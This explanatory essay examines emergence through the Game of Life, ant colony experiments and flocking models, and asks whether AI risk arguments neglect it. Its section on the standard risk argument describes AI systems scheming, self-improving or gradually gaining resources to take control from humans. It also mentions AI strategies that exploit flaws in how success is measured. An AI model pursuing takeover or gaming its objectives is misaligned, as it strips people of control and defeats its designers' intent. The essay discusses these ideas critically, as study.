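# Emergence in ant colonies and other large systems, and whether AI risk arguments neglect it

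## What is emergence, and which AI risk arguments are at issue?

A system shows emergence when it has properties or behaviour that its parts do not have on their own. For example, an ant colony can find the shorter of two paths to food although no ant compares the paths. A tornado is made of air, dust and debris, but a meteorologist can understand tornadoes well without knowing any particle physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes emergence as combining dependence and autonomy. The whole depends on its parts, but it also has regularities of its own that people can study without starting from the parts.

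The English philosopher George Henry Lewes introduced the term "emergence" in 1875, and British philosophers built theories of nature around it over the next fifty years. Those theories lost favour once quantum chemistry and molecular biology began to connect levels of nature that had seemed separate. Interest revived in the 1970s, when scientists turned to systems whose many parts interact in non-linear ways. AI researchers have since applied the word to a mixed group of surprises. Some critics now charge that the best-known arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe neglect emergence. Judging that charge requires a clear statement of the arguments and a clear idea of emergence, preferably from a case simple enough to check by hand.

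### A case to check by hand

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It has no players. Each square cell of a flat grid is either alive or dead, and time goes in steps. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise it dies. There are no other rules. Here is what they do to one arrangement of five living cells, the "glider" (# marks a living cell):

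```
Step 0      Step 1      Step 2      Step 3      Step 4
. # . .     . . . .     . . . .     . . . .     . . . .
. . # .     # . # .     . . # .     . # . .     . . # .
# # # .     . # # .     # . # .     . . # #     . . . #
. . . .     . # . .     . # # .     . # # .     . # # #
```

At step 0 the topmost living cell has one living neighbour, so it dies. The dead cell just below the middle of the bottom row touches three living cells, so it comes alive. Checking the other cells in the same way gives step 1. At step 4 the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further right. On an otherwise empty grid, it repeats this cycle forever.

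The cells, which are the units of this system, only switch on and off in place. Conway's birth-and-death rule contains nothing about movement or direction. It is a local rule, meaning that each unit responds only to what is near it. The glider's diagonal travel is a property of the whole system, or at least of a patch much larger than a cell.

People who work with the game soon think in terms of patterns instead of cells. These patterns include gliders, "glider guns" that emit gliders at regular intervals, and "eaters" that destroy any glider that runs into them. Conway proved that such patterns can form a universal computer, which can run any algorithm.

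### Weak and strong emergence

The glider is easy to work out, but the R pentomino, another pattern of five living cells, is not. It grows irregularly, throwing off gliders and leaving debris behind. Nobody has found a simple way to tell from the starting position whether it will grow for ever, so one has to run the game to find out. After 1,103 steps the pattern settles into a stable state that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

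*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) builds a definition on cases like this. Suppose we know the rule by which the parts of a system change state, and everything that comes from outside the system, including its starting position. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if we can derive it from this information, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step. Bedau meant "only" strictly. Even a calculating being of enormous speed would have to go through the steps.

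By that standard a lone glider hardly qualifies, since anyone who has followed one cycle can predict that it will be 1,000 cells further along its diagonal after 4,000 steps. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, used a looser test, on which gliders are a standard example. On this test, a phenomenon is weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level, so whether something passes depends partly on the observer. For questions about risk, a definition between the two seems most useful, on which weakly emergent behaviour follows from the parts and their rules, but in practice people can find it only by simulating or observing the system. Someone deciding whether to switch a system on wants to know whether anyone can predict what it will do, and it matters little whether a shortcut to that prediction is impossible or merely undiscovered.

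Chalmers, who kept the same two labels in *Strong and weak emergence* (2006), calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it from the truths about the lower level, even in principle. If such phenomena exist, current physics is incomplete and needs further basic laws to connect the levels. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. He argues that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains still could not deduce what seeing red is like.

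Bedau was unpersuaded by strong emergence in general, and found it "uncomfortably like magic". He criticized the philosopher Timothy O'Connor's version, in which the whole directly influences its parts, in addition to the effects the parts have on one another. Bedau could see no way for such a power to arise, and noted that philosophers seeking scientific evidence for it kept citing the same few papers, by then about twenty-five years old.

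The arguments about AI risk can be assessed without settling this dispute. A neural network runs as a program on a computer, and each of its states follows from its weights (the numbers set by training), its input and any random draws, all of which Bedau's definition allows for. The arguments about catastrophe concern what such a program will do, which is a separate question from whether it could be conscious. So only weak emergence matters here, and appealing to something beyond any possible analysis would add nothing to the arguments.

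Even when emergence is only weak, much about a system can remain unknown. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Anderson (1972) accepted reductionism, the view that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone can therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. One of his examples was ammonia, whose molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to pass through the base and turn the pyramid inside out, which happens about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had observed it flipping at a measurable rate. For a sugar of some forty atoms, it no longer makes sense to expect a flip, and all the sugar molecules that living things make spiral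 the same way. The same laws govern all these molecules and do not favour one orientation over its mirror image, but large molecules can still settle into one, and chemists then have to describe them differently.

Anderson's account of superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some very cold materials, shows how far knowing the fundamental laws can be from explaining their effects. Physicists had all the laws they needed about thirty years before anyone explained superconductivity. But Anderson also warned that the way complexity arises in simple many-body physics may have no useful parallel in biology and culture. That warning applies equally to reasoning from magnets or ants to AI.

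### A shorter description that still predicts

Surprise and difficulty depend as much on the observer as on the system. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, offer a criterion that depends less on the observer. They look for a new, shorter description of the system that still predicts its behavior. A physicist could in principle describe water by the position and momentum of every molecule. Fluid dynamics instead uses a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, so an engineer can ignore the molecules. Replacing many detailed variables with a few summary variables that still predict the system is called coarse-graining. The glider easily meets this criterion. Its position, heading and place in the four-step cycle replace the states of all the cells around it, and the forecast stays exact until the glider hits something.

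A shorter description is the minimum. Krakauer and colleagues, who all work at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems, say that the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

1. Scaling: as generic components multiply, a new internal organisation arises that a simpler description can capture.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly or abruptly as some control quantity such as temperature varies, and the new organisation lends itself to a new description. Freezing water is a familiar case.
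3. Compression: the system itself holds a compressed representation of something and uses it to work more accurately or more cheaply.
4. Novel bases: the system acquires a new internal "alphabet", a small set of elements from which it can encode the regularities it meets.
5. Generalisation: in a system that adapts, capabilities that arose from one task help with different ones.

A sudden jump is only one item on this list, and fluids meet the basic requirement without one. Compression and novel bases are internal to a system, so an observer cannot check for them from its outward performance alone.

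That matters most for systems that learn or evolve. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two routes to emergence. "Knowledge-out" emergence occurs in physics and chemistry, where many identical or nearly identical parts follow simple rules and produce complex structure. A quartz crystal, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed, although neither design nor natural selection gave it that property. "Knowledge-in" emergence occurs in organisms, brains, economies and trained neural networks, which draw large amounts of structured information from a complex environment and adjust their parts one by one to suit it. Ant trails and flocking birds are also examples of knowledge-in emergence, because evolution shaped the simple rules that each ant or bird follows.

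If training has in effect programmed a behaviour into a knowledge-in system such as a neural network, the behaviour's complexity comes from the training data, and calling it emergent adds little. Chalmers similarly observed in notes from 1990 that it feels wrong to call the output of an ordinary business program emergent, because the programmer put all the complexity there by hand, whereas in the Game of Life both the parts and their arrangement are simple. He grouped neural networks with the Game of Life, but Krakauer and colleagues treat language models as more like the programmed case. Their view is more convincing for models trained on vast quantities of human text, because complexity that seems to come from nowhere may already have been in the text. They do not rule out emergence in learning systems, but they ask for evidence of both the local mechanism and the summary variables it supports,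 and they find that evidence still incomplete for language models.

### What AI writers call emergent

Few AI papers use "emergence" that carefully. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, counted at least four meanings in research on language models alone, one of which is simply "learned from the training data". Three uses are worth distinguishing in an argument about risk.

Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, finds that academic authors use this definition most often. A typical example is three-digit addition, where a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) got 8% of the sums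 right and one with 175 billion got 80%.

A second use of "emergent" covers behaviour that nobody trained for, whatever the size of the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the term to strategies that designers did not explicitly encode or anticipate, and expressly does not assume a sudden jump or a new kind of agent. It adds that such a strategy may meet the designers' real requirements or may exploit a flaw in how they measured success. Rogers and Luccioni point out that "not trained for" can mean either that the training data held nothing relevant or only that the developers did not know what it held. ChatGPT's early ability to produce plausible, though often illegal, chess moves is less surprising given how many records of chess games are on the web.

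The remaining use is about populations. In a multi-agent system, several AI agents act in a shared setting and affect one another, and the group may do things that no member does. *Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines collective emergence as new abilities that no single agent can achieve and that come from repeated interaction. That definition is a little narrow, because the same survey lists herd behaviour and group polarisation, which are hardly abilities, among the results of simulations with up to a million agents. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) studied groups of ten agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the group tried to make its numbers add up to a hidden total, learning only whether the sum was too high or too low. Some groups developed complementary roles when the experimenter told each agent to think about what the others might do.

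Each of these uses of "emergence" needs its own evidence. A model can gain an ability as it is made larger, even if it runs alone, and many small, well-understood programs can together produce a result that none of their makers wanted. The Game of Life and the ant colony are closest to the case of many programs. Applying them to the inside of a single trained network takes a further argument, because its weights are not identical units following one simple rule.

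Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose one test for all such claims. Suppose that two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, carry information about some outcome Y. Their total information divides into four amounts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Information about an outcome is redundant if either of two parts provides it, and synergistic if only the two together do. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and Y records whether they landed differently, neither coin alone gives any information about Y, but the two together determine it, so Y's one bit is entirely synergistic. Riedl and Rosas hold that behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. This criterion would at least let people disagree about the same quantity. But it cannot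 be a sufficient test, because the two-coin example is what engineers call an XOR gate, which Chalmers had listed, along with filing cabinets and decks of cards, as something a useful definition of emergence should exclude.

### The standard risk argument

Arguments for AI catastrophe come in many versions. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) outlines the usual one, based on reading and many conversations with people who worry about AI risk ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Katja Grace wrote the outline in order to list the argument's gaps, but she is a careful critic and includes the reasons that believers give. The argument concerns superhuman AI systems, meaning systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and has three premises.

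1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If they build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems would be able to take control of it from humans.

Believers support the first premise by saying that goal-directed systems are economically valuable, because the owner of such a system can give it an objective and leave the planning to it. They add that training may produce goal-directed systems even when nobody intends it to. They also cite "coherence arguments", according to which a system with somewhat inconsistent preferences has reason to make them consistent, so a weakly goal-directed system may become strongly goal-directed over time.

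Proponents defend the second premise by arguing that good goals are hard to choose and hard to instil. Nobody has a usable way to specify what humans want. Proponents expect even small departures from it to be disastrous, because almost any goal gives a system a reason to gain control of resources, and because a future built on nearly human values might still lack most of what humans value. Goals that are useful at first and deadly later are easy to find. For example, a system that aims only to maximise a company's revenue could serve the company well until it had enough influence to pursue revenue at society's expense. Even if people chose a good goal, no known procedure would reliably give a machine that goal and no other.

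The third premise allows for a fast route and a slow one. A superhuman system might destroy humanity quickly, through powerful new technology, clever scheming or a cycle of self-improvement. Or AI systems might gradually accumulate money, influence and resources, which greater intelligence makes easier to get, until humans no longer decide anything important.

The word "emergence" appears in none of the three premises. The first is about any given system, the second is about the goals such systems would have, and the third is about what a set of badly motivated systems could do. Critics think the premises leave something out, but they disagree about whether a fuller account of how large systems behave would make the danger look greater or smaller. The questions are whether people who make the standard risk argument neglect emergence, in any of the senses above, and whether including it would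 change how likely catastrophe appears.

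## How does an ant colony solve problems that no ant understands?

Ant colonies are the usual example of emergence in living things, and biologists have run enough experiments on them to explain many cases step by step. No ant directs the colony, not even the queen, who lays the eggs. Each worker follows rules for responding to the scents, nestmates and objects near it. Yet colonies of some species find the shorter of two routes, send out more foragers when food is plentiful, and move into the best of several available nests. The methods differ between species, and individual ants are not always as simple as they are in popular accounts.

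### Finding the shorter branch

In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (1989), Goss, Aron and Deneubourg gave laboratory colonies a bridge to food that split into a short and a long branch and then rejoined. In most trials, nearly all the ants were soon using the short branch.

The ants can do this without measuring anything. An Argentine ant marks the ground with a pheromone, a chemical that attracts other ants, and at a fork it tends to take the branch that smells more strongly. As *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)* notes, it lays pheromone both on the way out and on the way home, so the timing of trips matters.

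Suppose the short branch takes one minute to walk and the long one takes two. Two ants leave the nest together, one by each branch. After a minute the first ant reaches the food. When it turns back, only the short branch has pheromone at the food end, because the second ant is still halfway along the long branch. So the first ant probably goes home the way it came. It gets there at minute two, just as the second ant reaches the food. At the nest end, the short branch now has two layers of pheromone and the long branch has one. The next ants to leave are slightly more likely to take the short branch, and they add more pheromone to it.

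This is positive feedback, a process in which an effect strengthens its own cause. It is also an example of stigmergy, coordination through traces left in the surroundings. The ants on the bridge don't have to meet, because each one responds to marks that earlier ants left on the ground.

### A formula for the fork

In 1990 Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues published a formula for the choice at the fork, based on experiments in which both branches were the same length. If A ants have already crossed by one branch and B ants by the other, the chance that the next ant takes the first branch is

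P(A) = (k + A)^n / [(k + A)^n + (k + B)^n]

k sets how much traffic is needed before the scent has much influence. While A and B are small compared with k, the ants choose the two branches about equally often. The exponent n sets how sharply their choice depends on a difference between the branches. Values of about k = 20 and n = 2 fitted the Argentine ants.

After 30 crossings by one branch and 10 by the other, the next ant takes the busier branch with probability 50²/(50² + 30²), or about 74%. After 100 crossings against 20, the figure is 120²/(120² + 40²), or 90%. A few more cases show how a lead grows:

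| Crossings so far (A, B) | A's share so far | Chance that the next ant takes A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11, 9 | 55% | 53% |
| 30, 10 | 75% | 74% |
| 60, 20 | 75% | 80% |
| 300, 100 | 75% | 88% |
| 100, 20 | 83% | 90% |

In the first two rows, the next ant's chance of taking A is slightly lower than A's share of the crossings so far, so A's lead tends to shrink. With more traffic and the same three-to-one lead, A attracts well over three-quarters of the new ants, so the lead tends to grow. For small leads, the change from shrinking to growing comes at 2k/(n − 1) total crossings, which is 40 with these values.

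That is why ants settle on one branch even when both are the same length. The first few dozen ants choose more or less at random, and chance usually leaves one branch slightly ahead. After about 40 crossings the lead becomes self-reinforcing, and nearly all the ants end up on that branch. Which branch they favor varies from trial to trial. A colony that settles on a single route has therefore not necessarily compared the routes, since the same process picks one when the routes are equal. A difference in length only makes the shorter branch more likely to get ahead early.

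If n were 1, the turning point would never come, and traffic would settle into some fixed split between the branches, usually not far from even. Researchers therefore long thought that each ant must respond disproportionately to stronger scent. *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)* tested this by filming individual ants instead of counting them at a fork. Twelve groups of 1,000 workers explored a circular arena one metre across, with fresh paper on the floor. The study found that an ant's response to pheromone was linear, and that the disproportionate effect came from the randomness of its walking. The formula therefore predicts traffic well but doesn't describe what happens inside any ant.

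*Do Ants Need to Estimate the Geometrical Properties of Trail Bifurcations* reports similar evidence from small robots that wandered semi-randomly and avoided obstacles, with no program for recognising a fork or judging its angles. At both symmetrical and asymmetrical forks, the robots behaved much like Argentine ants. The ants' behaviour at forks is therefore not evidence that they perceive a fork's shape, although they may still do so.

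### When the trail leads the wrong way

A colony has difficulty switching from an established route. Goss and colleagues also ran the experiment with only the long branch at first, then added the short one once the ants had a trail. The colony mostly ignored the shortcut. If 200 ants have crossed by the long branch and none by the new one, the formula gives the next ant a probability of 220²/(220² + 20²), or about 99%, of taking the long branch. An ant that does take the shortcut leaves only one faint mark, compared with 200 ants' marks on the long branch. The ants also renew the old trail faster than it evaporates, so it doesn't fade enough for the colony to start again.

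Following the scent and the ants ahead can kill an army ant, but it works very well on a trail that leads to prey or back to the nest. Couzin and Franks (2002), in *Self-organized lane formation and optimized traffic flow in army ants*, studied a species whose colonies have up to 200,000 virtually blind foragers and carry home more than 3,000 prey items an hour. In their model, simple rules about how each ant moves were enough to make the ants agree on a direction and form lanes that reduce congestion.

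Sometimes, though, rain or an obstacle cuts a group off from the main column. If its leading ants then run into the group's own trail, they follow it, and the column closes into a ring. Each lap adds scent to the ring, while the ground outside has none, so the ants may keep circling until they die of exhaustion. Biologists call this an ant mill. In 1921 the naturalist William Beebe described one about 1,200 feet around, in which each ant took about two and a half hours to complete a lap. Each ant in a mill follows the same rule it would follow on a working trail. Since mills seem to be rare, the rule probably helps colonies far more than it harms them.

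Some species have ways to escape from a bad trail. Pharaoh's ants mark unrewarding branches with a second pheromone that repels other ants. Crowding can also help. *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants* simulates colonies that are already using one food patch when a better one appears, with room for three times as many ants. When only 8 ants could feed at the first patch, even colonies of 150 foragers switched, because ants that found no room went elsewhere. When 72 could feed there, only colonies of more than about 2,000 foragers switched. A worse patch with plenty of room can therefore keep a small colony feeding there indefinitely.

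Crowding also explains what happens when the two branches of a bridge lead to different food sources. According to *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour*, ants choose at random when few are leaving the nest. As the flow increases, a trail forms to one of the sources. At still higher flows, the food becomes crowded and a second trail forms. The shift from random choice to a single trail resembles a phase transition, a rapid change in the order of a whole system when some quantity passes a threshold. Here the quantity is the flow of ants, and the individual ants need not change.

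### How many ants make a trail

Trails also fail if a colony is too small. The trail pheromone of Pharaoh's ants evaporates quickly, so a trail disappears unless other ants come across it in time and renew it. In 2001 Madeleine Beekman, David Sumpter and Francis Ratnieks investigated how large a colony has to be for that to happen. Myers (2006), in *Phase Transitions in Insect Populations*, sets out their model and their experiments. For a colony of n ants with x ants at a feeder, the model is

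dx/dt = (α + βx)(n − x) − sx/(s + x)

The first term is the rate at which ants arrive. Each of the n − x ants elsewhere may find the feeder by chance, at rate α, or by following the trail, at rate βx, which rises with the number of ants already using it. The second term is the rate at which ants lose the trail. Each ant does so at rate s/(s + x), which falls as the trail gets busier. (Myers prints a minus sign before βx, but the equation for the model's steady states, printed just below it, requires a plus.)

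Some round numbers, chosen only for easy arithmetic, show what the equation implies. If α is zero, which leaves out chance discoveries, and s = 10 and β = 0.001, a trail holds steady when β(n − x) = s/(s + x). In a colony of 150 ants, no value of x satisfies this, so every trail dies out. In a colony of 250 ants, two values do, about 37 and about 203. A trail with fewer than 37 ants loses them faster than it gains them and disappears, while a trail with more than 37 grows until about 203 ants are using it. Two identical colonies of 250 can therefore end up with a busy trail or none, depending only on how many ants happened to find the food at the start.

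Beekman and colleagues put a feeder of sugar solution 50 cm from the nest and varied the size of the colony. In colonies of fewer than 600 ants, the number at the feeder did not rise, which suggests that the ants were finding it only by chance. The number did rise in larger colonies, although some trials with more than 600 ants still produced no trail. The researchers then gave some colonies a head start by placing the feeder beside the nest until 20 to 40 ants were feeding, then moving it back to 50 cm. This made no significant difference in colonies of 300 ants. In colonies of 700, the number of ants at the feeder rose by an average of 4.6 ± 3.3 with the head start and 2.6 ± 3.3 without it.

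Myers concludes that the results confirm the theory, including the prediction that medium-sized colonies have two stable states. The evidence for that prediction is weaker than the evidence for a threshold near 600. The two averages differ in the predicted direction, but by less than the spread Myers gives for each. Myers also notes that some colonies may have had more foragers than others of the same size, which could explain why trails formed in some trials and not in others.

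Colony size can also affect behaviour unrelated to trails. Gal and Kronauer (2022), in *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies*, warmed the ground under ant colonies until the ants left the nest together. Larger colonies evacuated at higher temperatures than smaller ones. So measuring one ant's heat tolerance would not be enough to predict when its colony will leave.

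### Foraging without a trail

Trails are useful when many ants can harvest food in one place. Red harvester ants in the deserts of the American Southwest eat seeds that wind and floods scatter, and one ant can carry a seed home alone, so knowing where a nestmate found one would help little. The colony's problem is how many ants to send out, because foragers dry out in the desert, but the colony gets its water from the fats in the seeds they bring back.

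*Interactions with Combined Chemical Cues Inform Harvester Ant Foragers' Decisions* explains how a colony can match its foraging to the food supply even though no ant assesses it. A forager walks as far as 20 metres from the nest, searches until it finds a seed, and goes straight home. The length of its trip depends mainly on how long it searches, so foragers return more often when seeds are plentiful. They drop their seeds in a narrow entrance tunnel, 5 to 10 cm long, where they touch antennae with ants waiting to go out. Frequent contacts make a waiting ant leave sooner.

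*The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information* (Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon, 2012) tested this in 62 field trials with 13 colonies near Rodeo, New Mexico. In each trial, the researchers watched a colony for 20 minutes and stopped foragers from returning to the nest from the fourth to the seventh minute. Fewer ants went out during that time, and departures recovered after a delay once foragers could return.

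The researchers then built a model that works in short, equal time slots. If A_n ants return with food in slot n and D_n ants leave, the rate of departure α_n follows the rule

α_n = max(α_{n−1} − qD_{n−1} + cA_n − d, α_min)

The number of departures in each slot is random, with α_n as its average. Each returning ant raises the rate by c. Each departing ant lowers the rate by q, because one fewer ant is then waiting in the tunnel. The rate can also decay by d per slot, and it never falls below a small minimum, because a few ants go out even when none come back.

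Prabhakar and colleagues set q to 0.05 and d to zero, and adjusted c to fit each trial. Departures then level off when qD = cA, so if c equals q, one ant leaves for every ant that returns. If returns stop, the expected departure rate falls by 5% per slot and halves in about 14 slots.

The model reproduced the drop and the recovery reasonably well. The simulated departures followed the returns more closely than the real ones did, and the researchers think the model may have left out factors such as the shape of each nest's entrance. Fitting c to every trial also makes agreement easier to achieve. As a stricter check, they took c from two of a colony's trials and applied it to the colony's remaining trials, which changed the model's error by 15.5% on average. Reruns of the model with the same c differed by chance by 13% at low foraging rates, but by only 2.6% at high rates. The researchers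 treat the 15.5% change as comparable to this chance variation, which is fair only at low foraging rates.

Harvester ants do not rely on traces on the ground for this, so the process is not stigmergy. A harvester ant's return depends on having found a seed, so when seeds run short, the signal to go out weakens within minutes. An Argentine ant colony can stay on a poor route because its own traffic keeps renewing the scent trail.

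### Choosing a nest by quorum

A poor choice of nest is harder to correct than a poor choice of route, because the whole colony has to move again. Rock ants (*Temnothorax albipennis*) live in colonies small enough for researchers to mark every worker, which makes their house-hunting unusually easy to study. *Quorum sensing, recruitment, and collective decision-making during colony emigration* (Pratt, Mallon and Sumpter, 2002) attributes the colony's choices to interactions between poorly informed ants, each of which combines a little direct knowledge with indirect cues about what its nestmates have found.

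An ant that finds a possible nest inspects it. If the site seems good enough, the ant goes home and leads one nestmate back in a slow "tandem run", with the follower close behind. The nestmate inspects the site for itself and may start recruiting too. Once the number of ants in the new nest reaches a threshold, called the quorum, recruiters carry nestmates there instead of leading them. According to *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality*, an ant seems to need about two minutes in a nest to tell whether the quorum has been reached. Carrying is three times as fast as tandem running, as *Migration control* reports, so a site that reaches its quorum first quickly gains more ants than its rivals.

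A quorum reduces the chance that a few ants' mistakes lead the colony to a poor nest. Suppose, for illustration, that each ant accepts a good site 70% of the time and a poor site 30% of the time. If ten ants inspect each site and six must accept it, the good site has an 85% chance of reaching the quorum and the poor site has about a 5% chance. The calculation assumes that the ants judge independently, so it matters that recruits inspect the site themselves. If they trusted the ant that led them there, one early mistake could spread through the colony, much as an early lead does on a bridge.

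Waiting for a quorum takes time, and the ants can lower the threshold when a move is more urgent. The colony then moves sooner, but fewer mistaken ants are enough to commit it to a poor site.

Researchers have disagreed about whether any of the ants compare sites. Pratt, Sumpter and colleagues (2005), in *An agent-based model of collective nest choice by the ant Temnothorax albipennis*, noted that colonies can choose the best of several sites even when many of the ants organising the move have visited only one. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* proposes a simpler procedure, in which each ant has its own standard, recruits others to any site that meets it, and otherwise keeps searching. More ants accept a better site, so it fills up faster. The researchers tracked individual ants by gluing a radio tag half a millimetre wide to every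 worker in six colonies of 80 to 200 ants, and offered each colony three new nests. Their models with the threshold rule reproduced patterns that earlier researchers had attributed to ants comparing sites. This shows that the rule is sufficient to explain those patterns, but the ants may use a different one.

### Moving a load through a maze

Most of these problems exist only for colonies, so we can't test whether a colony solves them better than a single ant would. *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle that both individuals and groups can attempt. Longhorn crazy ants, which are about 3 mm long, had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers connected by two narrow slits. The ants mistook the load for food and tried to carry it home. People tried a larger version of the same puzzle. The obvious first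 moves don't work, and the load fits through the slits only after an indirect series of turns.

The ants worked alone, in groups of about seven, or in groups of about 80. The people worked alone, in groups of six to nine, or in groups of 26. In some trials the people wore masks and sunglasses and could not speak or gesture, so they could communicate only by pulling on the load. Giancotti gives the paper's success rates in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*. Very few single ants solved the puzzle. Small groups of ants solved it about half the time, and large groups always solved it if they had enough tries. About 60% of people working alone succeeded in fewer than 13 attempts, compared with about 17% of silent groups and about 75% of groups that could talk. The groups that could talk took longer because they discussed their moves.

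Larger groups of ants did better because they moved the load more steadily. In Dreyer and colleagues' model, an ant that has just taken hold pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then pulls in whatever direction the load is already moving. When few ants are pulling, each newcomer can change the load's direction, and the load wanders back and forth. When 80 are pulling, one newcomer makes little difference, so the load's direction acts as a short-term memory that no ant has to hold. The load keeps going until it hits a wall, then slides along the wall until it comes to an opening.

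*Ants vs. Humans* (2024), an announcement from the researchers' own Weizmann Institute, described the ant groups as acting in a "calculated and strategic manner". That is misleading, since Dreyer and colleagues assume that the ants always follow the same rules, whatever the puzzle's shape. Sliding along walls happens to work well in this maze, but the ants would presumably do it even in a maze where it worked badly.

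People lost this benefit because they each had different ideas about the solution. Silent groups tended to agree on the most obvious move, which was usually wrong. *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, a page by the Weizmann Institute laboratory that ran the experiment, adds that even groups that could talk did about as well as their average member, not their best one. People still did better than ants on average, and only the best ant groups beat the worst human ones, although popular reports made the ants sound like the winners. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, told the magazine Nautilus that one person solves the puzzle more easily than a large group of ants does.

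The same species also clears the way for its loads. *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* reports experiments in which researchers scattered gravel-sized beads on the route. Ants that were not pulling removed the beads most likely to get in the way, which made the journey significantly faster. An ant starts clearing when it comes across a fresh scent mark from a nestmate that is recruiting help, and after moving one bead it has a 25% chance of carrying on to others. The marks bring it to beads in the load's path, so the clearing looks planned even if the ant knows nothing about where the load is going. The experiments do not settle whether such a colony has aims of its own.

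### How simple is an ant?

In many of these explanations, the ants do very little thinking. Chapter 10 of the standard textbook *The Ants*, available on AntWiki, describes workers as using "rules of thumb", quick decisions in response to simple stimuli. For example, a fire ant follows a trail if the trail has enough pheromone. Such a rule works most of the time for one ant, and the combined result for many ants can be quite precise.

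A model with very simple ants can reproduce a colony's behaviour even if real ants are more capable, and several experiments suggest that they are. In a tandem run, one ant shows another the way between the old nest and the new one, and biologists who study this describe it as teaching. Longhorn crazy ants also use individual knowledge when they carry a load. A large group can get stuck in a dead end because it keeps pulling in one direction. Feinerman told CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, that individual ants who know the way home then free the group.

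Rock ants remember places, too. For *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants*, researchers painted marks on every worker in twenty colonies and let the ants explore an arena for a week. Only some colonies had an empty, high-quality nest to visit. The researchers then replaced that nest with an identical clean one, so that the ants could not recognize it by any scent inside, and destroyed every colony's old nest to force a move. How far an ant relied on its own memory or on cues from its nestmates depended on how certain the information was, so the ants were doing more than following the stronger scent.

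Better memory in individual ants does not always help the colony. Atlas of Science's *The memories of individual ants can make the whole colony less flexible* describes a test in which ants had a busy trail to a poor feeder before a good one became available. Ants that have learnt a route may keep using it whatever the ground smells like, and the result looks just like a colony ignoring a shortcut on a bridge because the old trail smells too strong. A model that includes only scent can therefore predict that the colony will get stuck but be wrong about the reason. Someone who relied on it might wipe away the trail and find the ants still walking the same way.

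## How far can the behaviour of a large system be predicted from its rules?

Biologists built their models of ant colonies by watching real colonies and adjusting the numbers until model and colony agreed. Predicting what a system will do from its rules, before anyone has seen it run, is harder, and success varies widely. In one model of flocking, whether a flock forms depends largely on two numbers. Some automated systems have surprised the people who wrote their rules. There is also at least one rule, short enough to fit on a single line, whose results have no general shortcut.

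### Flocking from a single rule

In *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles* (1995), Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues reduced flocking to one rule. Particles move across a flat square at the same constant speed, and a particle that leaves by one edge comes back in at the opposite edge. At each step, every particle takes on the average direction of all the particles within a fixed distance r, itself included, plus a random error:

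θ(t+1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθ

Here θ is the particle's direction and ⟨θ⟩ᵣ is the local average. The error Δθ can fall anywhere between −η/2 and η/2, so η sets the amount of noise. If a particle heading at 10° has two neighbours heading at 30° and 50°, the average of the three is 30°. The particle's next heading will be within about 3° of that average if η is 0.1 radians, but it could be in any direction if η is 2π.

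To tell whether a flock had formed, Vicsek and colleagues added up the velocities of all N particles and divided the length of the result by the largest value it could have:

v_a = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N| / (N·v)

where v is the speed of each particle. The result is 1 if all the particles move in the same direction and close to 0 if their directions are random. If three particles go north and one goes south, it is (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5. This is a drastic piece of coarse-graining, since one number replaces the positions and directions of as many as 10,000 particles.

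Whether a flock forms depends on crowding and noise. With 300 particles and very little noise (η = 0.1), a square 25 times as wide as r produced scattered groups, each going its own way. In a square only 5 times as wide as r, all the particles moved together. Lowering the noise at a fixed density also produced order once the noise fell past a threshold, which the researchers put at about η = 2.9 for very large systems. That is surprisingly high. It allows each particle to be wrong by up to 83° on either side at every step, yet with slightly less noise a common direction begins to appear. (The researchers print the density for this result as 0.4 particles per unit of area, but the particle numbers and square sizes they list for their fixed-density runs come to about 4.)

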